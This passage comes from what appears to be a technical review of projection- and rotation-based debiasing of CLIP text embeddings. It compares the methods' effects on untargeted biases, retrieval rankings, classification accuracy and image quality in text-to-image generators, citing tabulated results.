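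The factor grows as the projection removes more of the embedding. It equals $1/\sqrt{1-q^2}$, where $q$ is the cosine between the embedding and the removed direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.08 between occupation words and a gender direction, which gives a factor of only 1.003. The cosines between whole prompts in Chuang and colleagues' hair-colour test were 0.77 to 0.85, which give factors of 1.57 to 1.90. Serious amplification is therefore mainly a risk when projecting out raw group embeddings, and projecting out differences between groups instead largely avoids it.

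When the other attribute overlaps with the removed directions, a second term appears. With $r=c-Pc$ as the removed part and $d_1$ and $d_2$ as two group embeddings of length 1, the new bias is

$$\frac{\|c\|}{\|Pc\|}\,\text{bias}(c)+\frac{r\cdot d_2-r\cdot d_1}{\|Pc\|}$$

The second term can be positive or negative, so projection can also reduce an untargeted bias.

Gerych and colleagues propose a rotation called WRING that keeps the vector's length. It removes the same component but replaces it with one of equal length in a neutral direction $w$:

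$$c'=Pc+\|r\|\,w$$

The vector $w$ lies in the removed subspace, has length 1 and is equally similar to every targeted group. If the columns of $A$ are the group embeddings, scaled to length 1, then $w$ is $A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1$ rescaled to length 1, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. In the numerical example, the program replaces a component of length 3 with another of the same length, so the vector still has length 5 and the factor is 1.

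The rotation needs the raw group embeddings because, if the removed subspace contained only the difference between men and women, every vector in it would point towards one or the other, leaving no neutral direction. The rotation therefore has the same weakness as restoring the midpoint after removing raw averages. In the running example, it changes "an empty boardroom" from (2, 0, 4) to about (1.7, 1.1, 4), which adds the concept of a person to a scene without one.

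Gerych and colleagues tested both edits with three CLIP encoders on photographs of people, dogs and clothes. They removed bias on one attribute, such as gender, and measured how this changed the balance of another, such as race, in the top search results. They estimated the group directions from photographs or from text.

| Encoder | Source of directions | Targeted bias, before and after projection | Other bias after projection | Other bias after rotation |
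|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Photographs | 0.167 to 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Text | 0.167 to 0.150 | −0.6% | −0.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Photographs | 0.135 to 0.047 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Text | 0.135 to 0.161 | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Photographs | 0.145 to 0.040 | +5.3% | +1.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Text | 0.145 to 0.162 | +0.6% | +0.3% |

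When the directions came from photographs, rotation reduced the targeted bias about as much as projection did and hardly changed the other bias. The changes after projection varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points, so the increase of 5.3% could be due to chance. When the directions came from text, as they do in most methods for image generation, projection did not amplify other biases but barely reduced the targeted one.

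The length factor can't explain the increases in the table, because it divides all of a query's similarities by the same number and so leaves the order of the search results unchanged. A more likely cause is that each photograph's score depended partly on gender and partly on other features. Once gender no longer counts, the other features affect the ranking more.

Rotation also had little advantage in a classification test. Gerych and colleagues removed gender and used CLIP to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs. For the age group that CLIP classified least accurately, accuracy was 87.4% before the edit, 85.1% after projection and 85.6% after rotation. For skin tone, accuracy was slightly higher after projection (85.3%) than after rotation (85.0%).

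### Do other biases grow in generated images?

These tests all use cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, but an image generator receives the vector itself. If a projection removes a gender direction, any part of the generator's first layer that responds only to directions orthogonal to it gets the same input as before. The race signal in the prompt does not grow merely because the vector is shorter.

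The factor could return if a program rescales the edited embedding to its original length, as Tanjim and colleagues' method does by returning it to length 1. It could also return through normalisation inside the generator. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX normalise their text vectors between layers, which makes up for some of the lost length. The vectors have already passed through learned layers by then, so the increase may not match the simple formula. For differences between group averages, the factor would probably be close to 1 anyway.

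The ranking effect has no direct equivalent in image generation, because a generator does not retrieve its images from a fixed collection. A gender edit could still change the racial mix of the images if the generator has learned to associate gender with race, as in Shukla and colleagues' images of athletes.

*Embedding Arithmetic* offers some evidence from images, although its method adds gender vectors and removes nothing. The table shows race entropy before and after the method balanced only gender. Higher entropy means a more even mix of races.

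| Occupation | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.17 to 0.08 | 0.47 to 0.36 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.07 |
| Flight attendant | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.38 to 0.37 |
| Nurse | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.16 |

Race became less balanced in four cases, more balanced in three and stayed the same in one. With 100 images per occupation, most of these changes involve only a few people, so they don't show a general tendency to amplify racial skew.

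A direct test would project out gender alone and count how many people of each race and age appear with and without the projection, using the same starting noise. Fu and colleagues could do much of this without generating new images, by labelling the images from their gender experiment for race.

### What changes in the picture

Even when the right person appears, the image may look worse or show less of the prompt. FairImagen's ablation for gender suggests why.

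| Variant | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Projection bypassed | 0.817 | 0.631 |
| Projection and empirical noise | 0.808 | 0.567 |
| Projection and mean empirical noise | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Projection and random noise | 0.758 | 0.560 |
| Projection and a constant group shift | 0.757 | 0.541 |

CLIPScore was lowest when the program projected the embedding and then added something other than a typical group component. Adding empirical noise recovered most of the loss. We would expect this if the generator handles an embedding better when its group coordinate has a normal value than when it is near zero. Part of the benefit may therefore come from restoring the midpoint, which doesn't require choosing a group at random. The test probably used only 11 prompts, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

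A light projection can leave quality intact. In Fu and colleagues' main gender test, another projection method, SAL, lowered CLIPScore only from 0.785 to 0.779 and raised MUSIQ from 0.574 to 0.602, but it did little to balance the genders in the images.

Backgrounds and style can change too, as they did when Fu and colleagues targeted gender and race together in images of CEOs. Targeting gender alone kept the pictures coherent. Stronger noise is one possible cause, but the group directions could also contain some scenery from the training prompts. Diffusion models are also sensitive to their inputs, so even a harmless edit can rearrange a picture. Researchers could separate these causes by generating images from the same starting noise with a random edit of equal size. If that changed the backgrounds just as much, the group directions would not be the cause.

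The edit can also make people look less distinctly male or female. For the prompt "a person who works as a film director", Zhao and colleagues show that the unmodified CoDi drew mostly men, while SPD produced more gender-neutral people. They count this as successful debiasing. Fu and colleagues consider the same effect a defect and add noise partly to avoid it.

Whether androgynous faces are a good result depends on what the user wants. They may suit someone who needs one picture of a film director that doesn't suggest a gender, but they are a poor result for someone who wants a set of pictures showing both male and female directors.
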